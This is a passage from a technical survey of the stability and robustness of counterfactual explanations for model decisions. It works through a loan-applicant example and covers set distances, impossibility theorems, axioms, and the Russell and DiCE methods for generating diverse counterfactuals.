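- masking, which sets randomly chosen attributes to zero.

Masking Ana's income would turn her into someone with no income, which is not a small change, and Artelt and colleagues note that closeness then depends entirely on the mask. If noise changes the decision, Artelt and colleagues compare the original counterfactual with one that leads back to the original decision, whereas Wang and colleagues consider only noisy versions that keep the decision. The expected distance tends to rise with the number of attributes, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

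Wang and colleagues average over retrained models as well as noisy inputs. The result is a single number, so a high value doesn't show whether Ana's advice would change because her file was slightly different or because the lender had updated its model.

All these measures share a weakness that Laugel and colleagues point out. An explainer that gives everyone the same explanation gets a perfect score, however wrong the explanation is. Requiring validity doesn't solve the problem. If the lender told every refused applicant "income 40 and debt 10", the advice would always be valid and the ratio would be 0, but Ana and Ben would each have to make a change of 19, about twice what they need. A stability score therefore means little without the distance to the applicant.

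### Distances between sets of options

When each letter contains several options, a measure of stability has to compare two sets. Leofante and Potyka want every option in one set to have a close counterpart in the other, and the reverse. For an option c and a set S, let m(c, S) be the distance from c to the closest option in S. They define two set distances between S₁ and S₂:

mean set distance = ½ · (average of m(c, S₂) over c in S₁) + ½ · (average of m(c, S₁) over c in S₂)

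maximum set distance = ½ · (largest m(c, S₂) over c in S₁) + ½ · (largest m(c, S₁) over c in S₂)

If each set has only one counterfactual, both formulas reduce to the ordinary distance between the two counterfactuals, so they can be used to compare explainers that return one counterfactual with explainers that return several. For Ana's and Ben's single counterfactuals, both formulas give 20.

If Ana and Ben are each offered both routes, their letters have the same wording. Ana's options are the points (income 40, debt 20) and (income 31, debt 10), and Ben's are (40, 19) and (30, 10). Each point is 1 away from its counterpart, so both set distances are 1. This distance comes from the attribute that each option leaves unchanged, such as Ana's debt of 20 against Ben's of 19.

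Suppose the lender drops "income 40" from Ben's letter because it is the longer of his two routes. Ben's remaining option is still 1 away from the closest option in Ana's letter, but Ana's "income 40" is now 20 away from the closest option in Ben's. The mean set distance is ½ · (1 + 20)/2 + ½ · 1 = 5.75, and the maximum set distance is ½ · 20 + ½ · 1 = 10.5.

| Ana's letter | Ben's letter | Mean set distance | Maximum set distance |
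|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40 | Debt 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Income 40, or debt 10 | Income 40, or debt 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Income 40, or debt 10 | Debt 10 | 5.75 | 10.5 |
| Income 40, or income 41 | Income 40, or income 41 | 1 | 1 |
| Income 40 and debt 10 | Income 40 and debt 10 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is never smaller than the mean, and the gap between them can widen as the sets grow. If Ana had ten options and Ben had counterparts for only nine of them, with the same distances as before, the mean would be 1.95 and the maximum would still be 10.5. The mean can therefore be low even when one applicant learns about an option that the other doesn't. The maximum also understates this difference, because it averages the two directions. The Hausdorff distance, the usual way to compare two sets in mathematics, takes the larger of the two directions and would give 20.

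In the fourth row of the table, "income 40, or income 41" scores the same as the two real routes, so a study that claims both stability and diversity has to measure both. Set distances also favour explainers that return many options, since a large set is more likely to contain one close to any given counterfactual.

### When a small difference should change the advice

Wang and colleagues question the value of stability itself, asking whether explanations should stay the same after a slight change or vary to reflect it. Their example is research on how climate change affects sea turtles, where one would want explanations to respond to small changes in temperature. The sex of a hatchling depends on the temperature of the nest, and a few degrees can turn a mostly male brood into a mostly female one. A stable explainer that gave the same explanation at both temperatures would therefore be useless.

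They reply that the answer depends on the application, and for their own method they assume that the slight changes don't matter. The question then becomes how to define "similar". Suppose a lender refuses two applicants, aged 17 and 18, because both earn too little and the 17-year-old is also too young to borrow legally. The younger applicant has to be told about age, and the older one doesn't. A distance that counts every year of age equally would treat this pair like a pair aged 47 and 48, and would wrongly record the difference between their explanations as instability. The definition of "similar" should treat these two applicants as different.

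Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, answer a similar objection about models. They agree that a lender's new model should give different advice after a major economic change, and say that the advice should stay the same only after small changes, such as retraining on similar data.

The reply works only if the definition of similarity comes before the results. Otherwise, someone could make any explainer look stable by declaring two people dissimilar after seeing that their letters differ. The case of Ana and Ben is clear because the line that separates their letters does not affect the lender's decisions.

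Laugel and colleagues similarly found it unclear how much stability to expect of counterfactual explanations, since these are meant to be as local as possible. They thought stability still lacked a proper definition.

### Stability on an explanation card

Instead of scoring an explainer, a lender can tell each applicant how far the advice reaches. The applicant in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* who needs a balance of $14,000 now has $4,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be two years older when she reaches the target, so she is assuming that the advice doesn't depend on her age, as well as that similar applicants would get it. The paper turns these assumptions into two conditions:

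- **Stability of the counterfactual:** there is a range of values around the counterfactual, with a lower and an upper limit for each attribute, within which the model approves everyone.
- **Stability around the input:** there is a range of values around the applicant within which the model refuses everyone but would approve them all after the same change.

Ana's "income 40" meets neither condition. It lies on the decision boundary, so any range around it includes incomes slightly below 40, which the lender refuses. Any range around Ana also includes people who earn slightly less than she does, for whom 9 thousand more would not be enough.

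"Income 42" meets both. The lender approves every income above 40 whatever the debt, and a rise of 11 thousand gets approval for everyone with an income between 29 and 40 and a debt above 10, including Ben. However, it requires Ana to earn two thousand more than she needs for approval.

The paper proves that a counterfactual that meets neither condition is uninformative, meaning that it does not narrow down how the model might treat other cases. The test assigns random approvals and refusals to new cases and checks how well continuous models can match them. A counterfactual is uninformative if the models that agree with both the decision and the counterfactual can match these random outcomes as well as the models that agree with the decision alone.

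A range of approved values constrains a model's decisions on new cases, because any model consistent with that range must approve every case inside it. A single approved point adds no such constraint, because a continuous model can pass through it and still take any values at a finite number of other points. Knowing that higher incomes would also be approved is not enough on its own, because a new case has no chance of matching Ana exactly in every other attribute.

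The theorem applies to a reader who knows only that the model is continuous. If Ana knew that the lender used simple thresholds, she would learn a lot from "income 40". A range of a few pounds satisfies the conditions as well as a range of many thousands, so an explanation card states the size of the range.

The sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant without savings to save 100 DM (Deutschmarks). The advice holds as long as the applicant's savings stay above 100 DM and they don't open a checking account. A change in job or number of dependants may alter the decision. According to the card, applicants under 26.5 years who have no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings "are advised of the same changes".

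The condition does not fully support that last statement. It guarantees that the same change would work for those applicants, but an explainer could still recommend a different one. For example, a rise of 11 thousand would get Ben the loan, but an explainer that returns the nearest counterfactual would give him "debt 10".

The ranges are easy to compute for a decision tree because each leaf corresponds to a set of limits on the attributes. Other models may require a more laborious search.

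### Four kinds of robustness

Jiang and colleagues sort the literature into four kinds of robustness. The table applies each kind to Ana, and its last column gives the number of methods their survey lists under that kind.

| Robustness to | What changes | What should hold | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model change | The lender retrains its model | Ana's counterfactual is still valid | 18 |
| Model multiplicity | The lender has several equally accurate models | Ana's counterfactual is valid for more than one of them | 3 |
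| Noisy execution | Ana ends up slightly off the figures in her letter | She still gets the loan | 9 |
| Input changes | Ben applies instead of Ana | Ben's counterfactuals resemble Ana's | 5 |

Of the four kinds of robustness, only robustness to input changes counts as stability in the sense used here. The other three concern whether a counterfactual stays valid, and they account for 30 of the 35 methods. On the explanation cards, stability of the counterfactual is close to robustness to noisy execution, while stability around the input concerns similar applicants.

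The four kinds are still in use, for instance in Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*. But a single kind can cover several properties. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested methods against eight types of model change and found that the methods' ranking depended on the type. On breast cancer data, 94 per cent of one method's counterfactuals remained valid after small changes to the model's parameters, but only 11 per cent did after retraining from a different random start.

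"Counterfactual stability" is the term most likely to mislead, because Dutta and colleagues use it for a measure of robustness to model change. When they retrained a model on German credit data with one record left out, 27 per cent of the counterfactuals from one common method became invalid. Their measure takes random points around a counterfactual, averages the model's scores for them and subtracts the standard deviation of those scores. If an approval scores 1 and a refusal 0, "income 40" gets a counterfactual stability of about 0, because half of the points around it fall below the threshold. "Income 45" gets about 1 if the points stay within a few thousand of it. That score does not depend on what the lender wrote to Ben.

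## Proofs of what one counterfactual and a set of them can guarantee

Ana and Ben got different letters because they are on opposite sides of the line where the shorter route changes. For some models, every explainer that gives each person one reachable counterfactual provably has such a line somewhere. Explainers that return several counterfactuals can do better, but the proofs of this are for lists far too long to send to anyone.

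### Two neighbours near the centre of a disc

Leofante and Potyka describe a model with two numerical attributes that refuses every instance inside a disc and approves the rest. If the disc has centre (0, 0) and radius 10, and distance is measured in a straight line, the nearest counterfactual lies on the rim, straight outwards from the centre. For the instance (0.1, 0) it is (10, 0), and for (−0.1, 0) it is (−10, 0). The instances are 0.2 apart and their counterfactuals are 20 apart, a ratio of 100. For (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) the ratio is 1,000. The ratio has no upper limit, because the instances can be arbitrarily close together while their counterfactuals stay 20 apart.

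In this version the model approves instances on the rim. Leofante and Potyka count the rim as refused, which leaves (0.1, 0) with no nearest counterfactual. Every approved instance is more than 9.9 away, and there is always another slightly closer. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that little is lost in this case. A search will end at a point on the rim that doesn't change the decision, but the reader still learns from its distance that no closer instance gets a different decision. Leofante and Potyka's example also contains a misprint. The final inequality reads d(x, x₂) > k · d(x, x₂), which can't hold for any k of 1 or more. The left side should be d(c, c₂), the distance between the counterfactuals.

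The inequality refers to their definition of stability. An explainer E is (ε, k)-robust if, for all instances x₁ and x₂ that have the same decision and are less than ε apart,

maximum set distance between E(x₁) and E(x₂) ≤ k · d(x₁, x₂)

Here ε fixes which instances count as similar, and k fixes how much further apart than the instances their counterfactuals may be. With k = 1, the advice may differ by no more than the people do. (The maximum set distance is the stricter of the two set distances introduced earlier, and for single counterfactuals it is the ordinary distance.)

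In the disc, no choice of ε and k works for the nearest counterfactual. For ε = 0.01 and k = 1,000, the instances (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) are a counterexample. They are 0.002 apart, so their nearest counterfactuals may be at most 2 apart, but those counterfactuals are 20 apart. Moving the instances close enough to the centre gives a counterexample for any other ε and k.

Returning all the tied nearest counterfactuals doesn't help either. At the centre, every point on the rim is equally near, so the explainer returns the whole rim. At (0.1, 0) it returns only (10, 0). The maximum set distance between these two answers is 10, and the instances are 0.1 apart, so the ratio is again 100.

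### A limit on the distance between nearest counterfactuals

The ratio has no limit, but the distance itself does. Artelt and colleagues prove that, for two instances with the same decision,

distance between their nearest counterfactuals ≤ 2 · (distance between the instances) + 2 · (distance from either instance to its own counterfactual)

The example of Ana and Ben shows why. Ben's counterfactual is his nearest, so it is at least as close to him as Ana's is. The distance between the two counterfactuals is at most the length of the path through Ben, which is therefore at most twice the distance from Ben to Ana's counterfactual. The distance from Ben to Ana's counterfactual is at most the distance from Ben to Ana plus the distance from Ana to her counterfactual. For this pair, the limit is 2 · 2 + 2 · 9 = 22, and the real distance is 20. In the disc, the limit for the instances at 0.1 and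 −0.1 is 0.4 + 19.8 = 20.2, and the real distance is again 20.

Artelt and colleagues call the result rather trivial, and the disc shows that one can't improve it much without assuming something about the model. Even so, it guarantees that if an applicant is 0.5 short of approval and a neighbour is 0.1 away, their counterfactuals are at most 1.2 apart. Similar people who narrowly miss a loan therefore get consistent advice, while those far from approval may be told opposite things.

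If the model is linear, its decision boundary is flat and counterfactuals are stable. An instance's nearest counterfactual is the closest point on the boundary, so two neighbouring instances get neighbouring counterfactuals. Artelt and colleagues calculate how far the counterfactual moves when each of d attributes receives independent noise of up to ε in either direction. The expected squared distance is ε²(d − 1)/3, which grows with the number of attributes, and they call this a "curse of dimensionality". But the expected squared size of the noise itself is ε²d/3, so the counterfactual moves slightly less than the instance does. With 20 attributes and noise of up to 1, the instance moves by a squared distance of 6.7 on average and its counterfactual by 6.3.

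### Why advice has to jump for some models

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) rules out avoiding the jump by choosing a counterfactual other than the nearest. Its theorem concerns attribution methods, which give each attribute of an instance a weight. Subtracting the instance from a counterfactual also yields such weights. Ana's "income 40" becomes +9 for income and 0 for debt.

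They require two properties of the weights. The first is continuity, which means the weights never jump as the instance changes gradually. This is weaker than (ε, k)-robustness, because the weights can still change arbitrarily steeply. The second is recourse sensitivity. Suppose a person can move only a limited distance, called their reach, from their present instance. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, for everyone with a satisfactory outcome within reach, the weights point straight towards one such outcome. The size of the weights doesn't matter, so "earn more" would be enough for Ana without a figure. For people with no satisfactory outcome within reach, the weights can be anything.

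According to the theorem, for any given reach there is a model with a continuous score for which no attribution method is both continuous and recourse sensitive. The conditions, which are mild, are that what satisfies the person depends only on the model's output before and after the change, that some change of output would satisfy a person who is not already satisfied, and that there is room to move along a line longer than the person's reach. The theorem also holds if people can change only a few attributes at a time or move only in certain directions.

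The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one attribute. Let a model refuse everyone strictly between −10 and 10 and approve everyone else, and let people have a reach of 12:

- between −10 and −2, people can get approval only by moving left, so their weight has to be negative;
- from −2 to 2, they can get it by moving left or right, so their weight can have either sign but can't be zero;
- between 2 and 10, they can get it only by moving right, so their weight has to be positive.

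A continuous weight that goes from negative to positive must be zero somewhere, and here that can only happen between −2 and 2. Someone at that point would get no direction, although both directions lead to approval. The full proof builds a model of this shape for any reach and then places it along a line in a space with more attributes.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the gap with a website that accepts profile pictures only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If the person is slightly lighter than the background, lightening the person or darkening the background will help, and if the person is slightly darker, the opposite will. In one rejected picture the two were equally bright, so either change would have worked. Attribution methods based on the gradient of the model's score gave every pixel in this picture a weight of zero. A version of LIME, another attribution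 method, gave every pixel the same positive weight, but lightening the whole picture would not increase the contrast.

Nearest counterfactuals are recourse sensitive, because if the nearest one is out of reach, so are all the others. The theorem therefore implies that nearest counterfactuals must be discontinuous for some models. Fokkema and colleagues' example for counterfactuals is a disc. No choice of counterfactual at its centre is continuous with those of the surrounding points, because the counterfactuals on each side point in different directions.

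Ana's lender is another such model if applicants can change their figures by at most 10 thousand in total. An applicant with an income of 31 and a debt of 21 can then use only the income route, and one with an income of 29 and a debt of 19 can use only the debt route. Ana and Ben lie between them and can use both. The advice can't shift gradually from one route to the other, because if Ana did half of each, her income would be 35.5 and her debt 15, and the lender would refuse her again. So if each letter names only one route, two nearly identical applicants somewhere between those two cases must get different letters.

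### Ways out of the conflict

The conflict depends on how far people can move. With a reach of 8 in the one-attribute example, nobody between −2 and 2 can get approval, so the weight can pass through zero there without failing anyone. With a reach of 20, everyone can get approval by moving right, so "move right" is stable advice. But a person at −9.9 would then have to move 19.9, when moving 0.1 to the left would be enough. For one attribute, Fokkema and colleagues give the exact condition. Leaving aside people who are already satisfied, a continuous method exists only if we can give everyone with an option a direction that works for them, so that the people sent left never border on the people sent right.

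The shape of the approved region matters too. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the model's score is continuous and the approved region is convex, Fokkema and colleagues prove that everyone has a unique nearest counterfactual and that it changes continuously. With straight-line distance, the counterfactuals of two refused applicants are then never further apart than the applicants themselves. Linear models meet the condition. Ana's lender doesn't, because it approves an income of 40 with a debt of 30 and an income of 20 with a debt of 10, but refuses the point halfway between them, an income of 30 with a debt of 20. If the lender required both an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 10, the approved region would be convex, and Ana and Ben would both be told "income 40 and debt 10". Fokkema and colleagues consider the condition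 very restrictive, and adding a single squared term to a linear model can break it.

Another option is to accept the jumps because they are rare. Under straight-line distance, the instances with two equally near counterfactuals have zero total area. In the disc, the centre is the only such instance. But Fokkema and colleagues point out that everyone near such a point has a neighbour with very different advice, and in extreme cases everyone could be near one. Ana and Ben get different letters although neither is exactly on the line between the routes.

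An explanation can also describe a combination of attributes instead of individual ones. In the disc, "raise your distance from the centre to 10" is true for every refused instance and does not change abruptly between nearby instances. Fokkema and colleagues suggest using such combined attributes when the model is simple in terms of them. The person then has to work out how to change the combined attribute, which in the disc means choosing a direction, because the explanation does not give one.

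If none of these applies, they would keep recourse and give up stability, because the advice is meant to help people get a better decision. They also suggest returning a set of directions instead of one. In the one-attribute example, people between −10 and −2 would be told "left", those from −2 to 2 "left or right", and the rest "right". The sets still change abruptly at −2 and 2, but nobody's advice is replaced by its opposite, because "right" is added at −2 and "left" is dropped only at 2.

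### Returning every option within a tolerance

Leofante and Potyka turn this idea into an explainer they call exhaustive, which returns every counterfactual whose distance from the instance is at most the nearest counterfactual's distance plus a tolerance ε. They prove that if two instances have the same decision and are less than ε/2 apart, each instance's set contains the other's nearest counterfactual.

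Call the instances x₁ and x₂ and the distance between them s. Let n₁ and n₂ be their distances to their nearest counterfactuals, and let c₁ be the nearest counterfactual of x₁. The proof has three steps:

1. n₁ ≤ s + n₂. Because the instances have the same decision, any counterfactual for x₂ is also one for x₁. From x₁ one can get to it by way of x₂, and the nearest counterfactual of x₁ can't be further away than that.
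2. d(x₂, c₁) ≤ s + n₁. From x₂ one can get to c₁ by way of x₁.
3. d(x₂, c₁) ≤ n₂ + 2s. This comes from putting the first step into the second. If s is less than ε/2, then c₁ is less than n₂ + ε away from x₂, so the explainer returns it for x₂ as well.

For Ana and Ben, s is 2, so any tolerance above 4 guarantees that Ben's set contains Ana's nearest counterfactual. A tolerance of 2 is enough here, because Ana's counterfactual, at an income of 40 and a debt of 20, is 11 away from Ben, and his own nearest counterfactual is 9 away.

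The proof assumes very little about the model, which can be a neural network or a set of rules, but it does assume that the distance is the same in both directions and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In practice, the effort often differs by direction, since borrowing five thousand is easier than repaying it. The proof still holds if we replace 2s with the distance from one instance to the other and back.

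One can't improve on ε/2 without further assumptions, as the centre of the disc shows. Every point on the rim is a nearest counterfactual for the centre. With a tolerance of 0.5, an instance 0.2 to the left of the centre has its nearest counterfactual at 9.8 and a limit of 10.3, so the rightmost point of the rim, 10.2 away, still qualifies. For an instance 0.3 to the left, the limit is 10.2 and that point is 10.3 away, so it no longer qualifies.

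The explainer works very well for the two neighbours from the start of the section, at 0.1 and −0.1. It gives each one the whole rim and a thin band of approved instances beyond it. The bands differ slightly, and the maximum set distance between the two answers is 0.2, the same as the distance between the instances. The ratio of these distances has fallen from 100 to 1.

### Options near the edge of the tolerance

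The guarantee so far covers only nearest counterfactuals. Leofante and Potyka extend it to the others by measuring how much of the tolerance each one leaves unused. A counterfactual c is δ-safe for x if

δ = (nearest distance of x) + ε − d(x, c)

and δ is not negative. They prove that c is also in the set of every instance that has the same decision and is less than δ/2 away from x. The steps are the same as before. Moving from x to a neighbour at distance s brings c at most s further away and reduces the limit by at most s, so c stays within the limit as long as 2s is less than δ. The nearest counterfactual is ε-safe, which gives the earlier result.

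With a tolerance of 3, Ana's set includes the following options.

| Option | Distance from Ana | Safety δ | Refused applicants certain to get the same option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40 | 9 | 3 | All those less than 1.5 away |
| Debt 10 | 10 | 2 | All those less than 1 away |
| Income 40 and debt 18 | 11 | 1 | All those less than 0.5 away |
| Income 43 | 12 | 0 | None |

The guarantee is strongest for the options that require the least change from Ana, which is the right order because she is most likely to choose them. But an option with a safety of 0 can disappear after an arbitrarily small change, and this can be a serious loss. Suppose the tolerance is 1. Ana's set then covers distances up to 10, just enough to include "debt 10". An applicant with the same debt and an income of 31.1 has a nearest distance of 8.9. That applicant's set only goes up to 9.9 and excludes the debt route,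 so an extra £100 of income has removed half of the advice. The maximum set distance between the two sets is 9, which is 90 times the distance between the applicants, and a smaller income difference would make the ratio larger.

Choosing another tolerance doesn't solve this, because for any tolerance there are applicants whose two routes differ in length by exactly that amount. Even the exhaustive explainer is therefore not (ε, k)-robust. Leofante and Potyka settle for a weaker property, which requires only that the explanations for sufficiently similar instances include each other's nearest counterfactuals. This holds for Ana and her neighbour, since both are still told about the income route.

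### The length of a complete list

The exhaustive explainer achieves its guarantee by returning large sets of counterfactuals. In the disc with a tolerance of 0.5, it returns the entire rim, which has infinitely many points, for every instance within 0.25 of the centre. With a tolerance of 3, Ana's set contains every income from 40 to 43, with many slightly different debts for each.

If attributes can take only a few values, the set is finite, but it can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. For example, suppose a form has 20 yes-or-no questions and a model approves anyone who answers yes to at least ten. A person who answered no to all 20 has 184,756 nearest counterfactuals, one for each way of choosing ten questions, and the exhaustive explainer returns all of them even with a tolerance of 0.

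The list can be hard to compute as well as to read. Amgoud and Cooper study models written as logical formulas over yes-or-no attributes. Checking that a given change alters the decision is quick, but checking that no smaller change would do so is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every model. The exhaustive explainer has to find the distance to the nearest counterfactual before it can apply its tolerance, and then find every counterfactual within the limit.

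Because much of the list is redundant, Leofante and Potyka also propose a practical method that keeps only a few counterfactuals that differ enough from each other. They prove a limit on its running time but test its stability only by experiment.

### When a short list changes

Shortening the list can bring the instability back. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 40, debt of at most 10, or savings of at least 15, all in thousands. Cara has an income of 31, debt of 20 and savings of 4.8. Dan has the same income, debt of 20.3 and savings of 5. They are 0.5 apart, and the lender refuses both.

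| Route | Change Cara needs | Change Dan needs |
|---|---|---|
| Income 40 | 9 | 9 |
| Debt 10 | 10 | 10.3 |
| Savings 15 | 10.2 | 10 |

If the lender lists the two shortest routes, Cara's letter reads "income 40, or debt 10" and Dan's reads "income 40, or savings 15". Cara doesn't learn that savings would help her, and Dan doesn't learn that repaying debt would help him, although these routes are only 0.2 and 0.3 longer than the ones in their letters.

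| Options in each letter | Maximum set distance between the letters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 |

Here the letters with two options are less stable than those with one. Cara and Dan have the same shortest route, so letters with one option would have matched. They differ on which route comes second, so their two-option letters differ, and neither letter has room for both second routes. Adding options can make explanations more stable, as it did for Ana and Ben, but not every added option does.

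The triangle argument also shows where a list of routes can safely end. Moving from one person to another at distance s changes the length of each route by at most s, so two routes can swap places only if their lengths differ by at most 2s. For this lender the limit is s, because each route depends on a different attribute and s is the sum of the changes in all of them. Cara's second and third routes differ by 0.2, so they can swap for someone only slightly more than 0.2 away. Her first and second routes differ by 1 and keep their order for everyone less than 1 away. A lender that wanted short, stable letters could end each list at a wide gap, which for Cara means listing one option or all three. But the gaps differ from person to person, so a rule for what counts as wide would have its own borderline cases.

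Choosing the options for diversity instead of length doesn't avoid the problem. Debt and savings differ equally from income, so a diversity rule that can add only one of them has to break the tie some other way.

### The same explanations for everyone with the same decision

Amgoud and Cooper's Equivalence axiom requires an explainer to give the same explanations to everyone with the same decision, whether or not they are similar. This is the most extreme way to treat similar people alike. Equivalence is one of the nine axioms from which they prove what an explainer can and can't do. In their framework, each attribute has a finite number of possible values, and an explanation is a set of values, such as "income 40", rather than a complete instance.

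| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every instance gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Instances with the same decision get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation names only values that the instance has. |
| Coreness | An explanation names only values that every instance with the same decision has. |
| Sceptical Validity | Changing exactly the named values of the instance changes the decision, whatever the new values are. |
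| Novelty | An explanation names only values that the instance doesn't have. |
| Weak Validity | Giving the instance the named values changes its decision. |
| Strong Validity | No instance with the named values gets the original decision. |

Feasibility, Coreness and Sceptical Validity suit explanations of the form "if your debt had not been 20", while Novelty and the other two kinds of validity suit the usual form, "if your income had been 40".

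Some combinations of properties are impossible even without a requirement to treat people alike. An explainer can't always find a non-empty explanation that satisfies Coreness, because the instances with a given decision may have no value in common. Success, Novelty and Strong Validity can't all hold together either. Amgoud and Cooper prove this with a model that gives one decision to a single combination of two values and another decision to everything else. An instance that already has one of the two values needs only the other to get the first decision. But the other value doesn't guarantee that decision by itself, which violates Strong Validity, and an explanation that named both would include a value the instance already has, which violates Novelty.

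Equivalence, Success and Non-Triviality cannot all hold if either Feasibility or Novelty is also required. The proof for Feasibility takes two instances that have the same decision but no value in common. Equivalence requires them to share an explanation, but each needs a non-empty one made of its own values. The proof for Novelty uses a model with two yes-or-no attributes that gives the same decision to "no, no" and "yes, yes". A shared explanation would have to contain a value that neither instance has, but together the two instances have every possible value.

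Nearly every explainer in use returns the closest counterfactuals under some distance. Amgoud and Cooper show that such explainers satisfy Success, Novelty and Weak Validity, and that Weak Validity implies Non-Triviality. Because they have these properties, none of them can satisfy Equivalence for every model.

They can still satisfy it for particular decisions. Ana's lender can send "income 40, or debt 10" to every refused applicant, since each option is new to all of them and would get any of them approved. It can't send one answer to all approved applicants who ask what would have led to a refusal. For someone with a high income and a low debt, the answer has to include both a low income and a high debt. But the lender also approves people with that same low income and hardly any debt, and the low income is not new to them.

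An explainer that satisfies Equivalence therefore has to give up another property. It can give up Non-Triviality and return the same empty explanation for everyone, which satisfies Success, Equivalence, Feasibility, Coreness and Novelty. Amgoud and Cooper use this explainer in a proof and note that it provides no information. Or it can give up Success and return only the values shared by every instance that receives the same decision. In their running example, a model recommends an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity, and it recommends the beach exactly when the weather is hot. "If it had not been hot" therefore explains every beach recommendation. The model recommends the mountain for a climber in mild weather and for a skier in freezing weather. These two cases share no values, so the explainer returns no explanation for them.

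Giving up Novelty and Feasibility works better. The explainer then returns every set of values that rules out the original decision for anyone who has them. The climber and the skier get the same nine explanations. Two are short, "if it had been hot" and "if your favourite activity had been reading", and the other seven are complete combinations of weather and activity that lead to the beach or the cinema. One of the seven is freezing weather with climbing, which changes only the weather for the climber and only the activity for the skier. Each has to work out which values in an explanation differ from their own.

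## Experiments with methods that generate diverse sets

The exhaustive explainer returns every option, so it does not have to choose between them. An explainer that returns only a few has to find counterfactuals that differ from each other, and researchers have built that requirement into the search in several ways.

### Forbidding changes already offered

Wachter and colleagues had suggested running the search for a counterfactual several times and keeping the different results. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, points out that this can't work for linear models, which multiply each attribute by a weight and add up the results. The search then has a single minimum, so every run ends at the same counterfactual. Russell's method finds the nearest counterfactual, forbids the change that produced it, and searches again.

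The lender's rule is linear and approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 20. Ana, with an income of 31 and a debt of 20, is 9 short. The first run might return "income 40". The next run is not allowed to change income, so it returns "debt 11". The method then forbids changes to debt as well, but this leaves Ana no way to get the loan, so it lifts that last ban, gets "debt 11" again and stops. Ana receives two different options, and nobody had to choose the number of options in advance.

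Real credit files make the search harder because one attribute can hold both amounts and codes. In a dataset of home-equity loans from the credit-scoring company FICO, the attribute for months since the last missed payment holds either a number of months or a code such as −7 for "condition not met". A search that treats codes as ordinary numbers can return meaningless values. For example, on the law-school data, Wachter and colleagues' method often proposed a race of −0.7, where 1 meant black and 0 meant anything else.

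Russell writes the search as an integer program, a linear optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The constraints allow each attribute either an amount or exactly one code, and standard software finds the nearest counterfactual without random starting points. Bans on later changes apply separately to amounts and codes, so if one counterfactual changes the number of months, later ones can't propose another number but can still propose a code.

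In the law-school data, the model predicted above-average results for a white student with a test score of 39 and an earlier grade average of 3.1. Wachter and colleagues' single counterfactual for this student, from a different model, was a test score of 34. Russell's method gave three changes that would each lead to a below-average prediction: a test score of 33.9, a grade average of 2.5, or being black. Only 6 per cent of the students in the data were black, so the distance measure treated a change of race as a large change, and a method that returned only the nearest counterfactual would not have shown this student the model's racial bias.

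Three of the five students received only one option, because the change it required was unavoidable. Russell considers this lack of "gratuitous diversity" an advantage.

On the FICO data, which has 23 attributes, the lists grew longer and worse. One applicant received eight options, the last of which changed 13 attributes. Late in the process, the method can't ban certain large changes without making approval impossible, so they appear in every further option while the minor changes vary. Russell advises cutting the list short before sending it to anyone.

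### Rewarding distance between the options

DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, works for any model whose score has a slope that a search can follow, including neural networks. It chooses all k counterfactuals together by minimising one quantity:

loss = (1/k) · sum of yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) · sum of d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det K

The terms penalise options that don't get the desired decision y, penalise distance from the instance x, and reward diversity, measured by the determinant introduced earlier. After trying different weights, Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 for everyone. They thought it problematic to give people explanations produced with different settings.

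For the first term they replaced Wachter and colleagues' squared penalty with a hinge loss:

yloss = max(0, 1 − z · logit(f(c)))

Here z is 1 if the person wants an approval and −1 if they want a refusal. The logit turns a probability into an unbounded score that is 0 at a probability of 0.5. For someone who wants an approval, a candidate with a probability of 0.4 has a penalty of 1.41, one with 0.6 has a penalty of 0.59, and any candidate above about 0.73 has none. The squared penalty would keep pushing a candidate at 0.8 towards 1, so the applicant would be told to earn more than necessary.

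To put distances on a common scale, DiCE divides numerical changes by the median absolute deviation, as Wachter and colleagues did, and by default it first rescales all attributes to run from 0 to 1. Any change in a categorical attribute counts as 1, so getting a doctorate counts as much as changing the purpose of a loan. Mothilal and colleagues considered basing categorical distances on how common each category is, but a common category can still be hard to reach.

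The search starts from random points and follows the slope of the loss for at most 5,000 steps. During the search, a categorical attribute can be a mixture, such as partly renting and partly owning. A penalty keeps the parts summing to 1, and at the end the method picks the category with the largest part.

Searches of this kind tend to change many attributes slightly, so a final step undoes small numerical changes one at a time as long as the decision holds. Suppose the search gives Ana "income 41 with debt 19" at the original lender. The step puts her debt back to 20, and because the lender still approves, the option becomes "income 41". The step only undoes changes below a threshold, so a large unnecessary change would remain.

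### Results on four datasets

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 random instances from each of four datasets. They trained a neural network and a linear model on each dataset.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Numerical attributes | Categorical attributes | Accuracy of the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 2 | 6 | 82% |
| LendingClub | Repayment of a loan | 4 | 4 | 66% |
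| German credit | Good or bad credit risk | 5 | 15 | 77% |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | 1 | 4 | 67% |

The experiments on neural networks compared DiCE with two simpler methods. One ran a search for a single counterfactual from several random starting points, and the other was DiCE without the determinant. Each method had to produce between one and ten counterfactuals. Validity was the number of distinct valid counterfactuals divided by the number requested.

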